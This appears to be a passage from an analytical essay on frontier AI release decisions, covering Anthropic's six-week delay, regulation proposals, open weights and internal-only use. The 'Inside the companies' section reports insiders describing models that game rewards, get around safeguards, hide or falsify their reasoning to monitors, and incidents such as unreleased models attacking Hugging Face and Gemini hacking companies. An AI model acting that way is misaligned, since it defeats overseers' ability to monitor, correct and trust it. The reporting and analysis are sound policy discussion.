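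The training delay had a different purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as part of this work, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

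The six weeks serve a practical purpose because Anthropic assigned people to reduce the danger in the meantime. Its condition for January is also better than a fixed date, because it lets the results affect the decision. But the company has not published what result it requires, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met the condition.

Six weeks is also short given how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months, and a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is substantial by that standard.

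The timing may have reduced the cost of the pause on releases. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so its customers already had new models. The company's shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence of what a delay will cost, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to ruin the company.

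Amodei also thinks the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, which is how box cases are usually described. He is right, but a developer that has done everything it can still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small". A year earlier he had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, so he is claiming that careful work can greatly reduce the risk.

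Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company can, or how it would find out that it could not. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant country and company would be desirable. Amodei's first objection to a pause, that authoritarian states might build AI first, would not apply if they paused too.

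The criticism of the missing safety case is fair. Someone can believe that p depends on human choices and still doubt that anyone yet knows which choices would make it small. A stopping rule that depends on the developer changing its mind is weak protection, because the developer has strong reasons not to. Writing down the stopping conditions in advance, as Saunders advises, would solve part of this problem.

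Amodei does not want companies alone to decide, and in June he had already called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, which would go beyond President Trump's executive order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that action was urgent because legislation moves far more slowly than AI models, which had gone in only four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

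His November outline would require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or let their staff use it. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei considers two ways to slow development. A government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making safer technology.

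Mowshowitz supports audits and evaluators but doubts they will have much effect. The large companies already test their models before release, and a company could write a risk report that met the law's requirements while hiding what mattered. He also says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A regulator with the power to stop a release would solve much of this problem, as long as it had its own experts and a clear idea of which risks to refuse.

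### The case for releasing

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about what AI can do, people will die because of unnecessary delay.

The number of lives lost depends on how much the delay postpones the cure. A disease that kills about 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria, would kill about 69,000 more if a six-week delay in releasing a model put off the cure by six weeks. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about nine in a million, if only people alive now are counted. For all cancers together, which kill about ten million people a year, the figure would be about one in 7,000.

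Someone who thinks AI carries a risk of several per cent will find those reductions small. But a supporter of release can reply that nobody has shown that one company's six-week delay achieves even that much, especially if its rivals continue. The people who would die waiting for a cure are real. However, a model release is only one step towards a cure, and laboratory work, trials and manufacturing may take years whatever the model can do, so a short delay in release may not delay the cure at all.

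AI companies can deliver some scientific benefits without a general release of their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. But mathematics is the easiest case, because a small staff can choose famous problems and publish the answers. A company's employees can't know what every hospital, farm and small laboratory needs, and people in those places would have to use a model to find out what it can do for them.

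The defensive argument is strongest for cybersecurity. Anthropic found more than 18,000 problems in its own systems, and Amodei says these are representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If so, organisations without access to a strong model probably have many flaws they don't know about. Attackers may later find these flaws with a stolen model or one built by a rival. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, which suggests roughly how long defenders have before others can build similar tools.

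This argument supports giving defenders access first, but not keeping a model secret, since flaws that nobody looks for stay unrepaired. It also counts against limiting access to a few large partners for a long time, because a small hospital's software may be just as easy to attack as a bank's. How long access should stay restricted therefore depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find, and the restriction is much less useful once attackers have an equivalent model.

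Wider access also lets more people examine the models. Amodei told TIME that how dangerous AI systems will be is "an empirical question", which Anthropic means to answer by building and studying them. Outsiders can help answer it only if they can use the models too. If a model is unreleased, the public has to rely on the developer's account and on what anonymous employees tell reporters. Embedded evaluators help, but a few people chosen by agreement with the company will look for fewer things than thousands of independent researchers would.

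Release can also spread power. In its November proposal, OpenAI argues that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If two companies kept the most capable systems for their own staff, anyone who worries about a small group using AI to seize control should count that among the dangers of not releasing them.

Hosted access solves only part of that problem, because the company still controls the service and may keep a stronger model for itself. People who worry most about concentrated power therefore often want developers to publish the weights.

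### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights prevents any company or government from withdrawing them for political or commercial reasons, but it also prevents anyone from withdrawing them for safety reasons. The misuse classifiers that Anthropic is waiting to improve would offer little protection, because anyone running the model on their own computers could leave them out. Anthropic could not safely publish the weights of a similar model by the standard it set for its own general releases.

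In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that publishing a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably cause many deaths on average. But he also thinks open models reduce the larger danger of losing control of AI, because they help outside researchers and make the technology's abilities more visible. On balance, he was reluctant to campaign against releasing models at that level of capability.

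His argument is hard to dismiss on expected value, but it is much harder to justify to the people who would die in the attack. It also depends on how much safety research needs the most capable open models. If researchers could learn nearly as much from slightly weaker ones, or through supervised access to stronger ones, accepting the extra deaths would achieve very little.

Much of the dispute is about what a new model should be compared with. If an equally capable open model already exists, releasing another adds little danger, because anyone who wants to misuse one can use the first. It also adds less benefit. The decision matters most for a model clearly stronger than everything available. This reasoning supports a tiered rule, in which developers could freely publish weak models, would have to test stronger ones with the safeguards removed, and would keep the weights of the most dangerous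 ones private. The rule would need regular revision, because defences improve and the strongest open model changes.

Thieves could also undo a developer's decision to withhold a model. Stealing the model's weights could have the same effect as an open release, except that nobody would have tested the model for open release or warned the people who need to defend themselves. A company that withholds a dangerous model therefore needs to guard it well for as long as it remains dangerous.

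### Inside the companies

On 24 November, six days before Anthropic's announcement, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

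The sources gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning rewards in ways its trainers did not intend, and it may get around its safeguards if that raises its score. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but the most advanced internal models were showing less of this reasoning and in some cases gave a false account that would satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

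This is serious evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it. The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no figures for how often the models deceived anyone. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen models that the public has not, and some of what they describe fits events that the companies have confirmed, such as the attack on Hugging Face by unreleased models.

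The report led to calls for action in Washington. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that putting off action until the next year was indefensible. Hearings would be useful if they gave employees legal protection and produced details that others could verify. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

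People within the companies were also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a version in which outsiders could use products for business, science and mathematics that lack the model's full abilities. This looks like a compromise between releasing a model and not building it, and whether it is cautious depends on where the danger comes from.

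In the running example, the present world is worth 100 and a safe release adds 50. Suppose that internal use alone brings a benefit of only 5 and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, perhaps because the model could escape or interfere with the training of its successor. Suppose also that releasing the model to everyone adds another 2% risk.

| Decision | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if all goes well | Expected value |
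|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build the model | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Keep it internal | 90% | 105 | 94.5 |
| Release it | 88.2% | 150 | 132.3 |

Keeping the model internal is the worst of the three choices because it carries most of the risk and gives up most of the benefit. If release added a 40% risk instead of 2%, the expected value of releasing would fall to 81, and the best choice would be not to build the model. Internal use would be better than not building it only if the risk were below about 5% or the benefits to everyone else were larger. A company might meet one of these conditions if it used the model mainly for safety research or medicine, but it might not if it used the model mainly to build a stronger one.

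The figures are invented, but several developers have already had incidents before or apart from any public release. Besides the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, KTVU lists a Google test in which Gemini hacked into three companies, and a test of Meta's Muse in which a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. None of these was a catastrophe, but they show that a model can affect people outside a company while the company is still deciding whether to release it.

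Developers have begun to decide on internal use separately from public release. Anthropic, for example, delayed giving staff full use of a frontier model. According to Scripps News, the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. The wait is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without human intervention. Two weeks allows time for some tests, but a model that can hide its reasoning may be able to do so for longer.

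When Mills asked Anthropic about its employees' fears, a spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models. A developer's staff have usually been working with a model for some time before the developer considers releasing it, so some of the risk comes before that decision.
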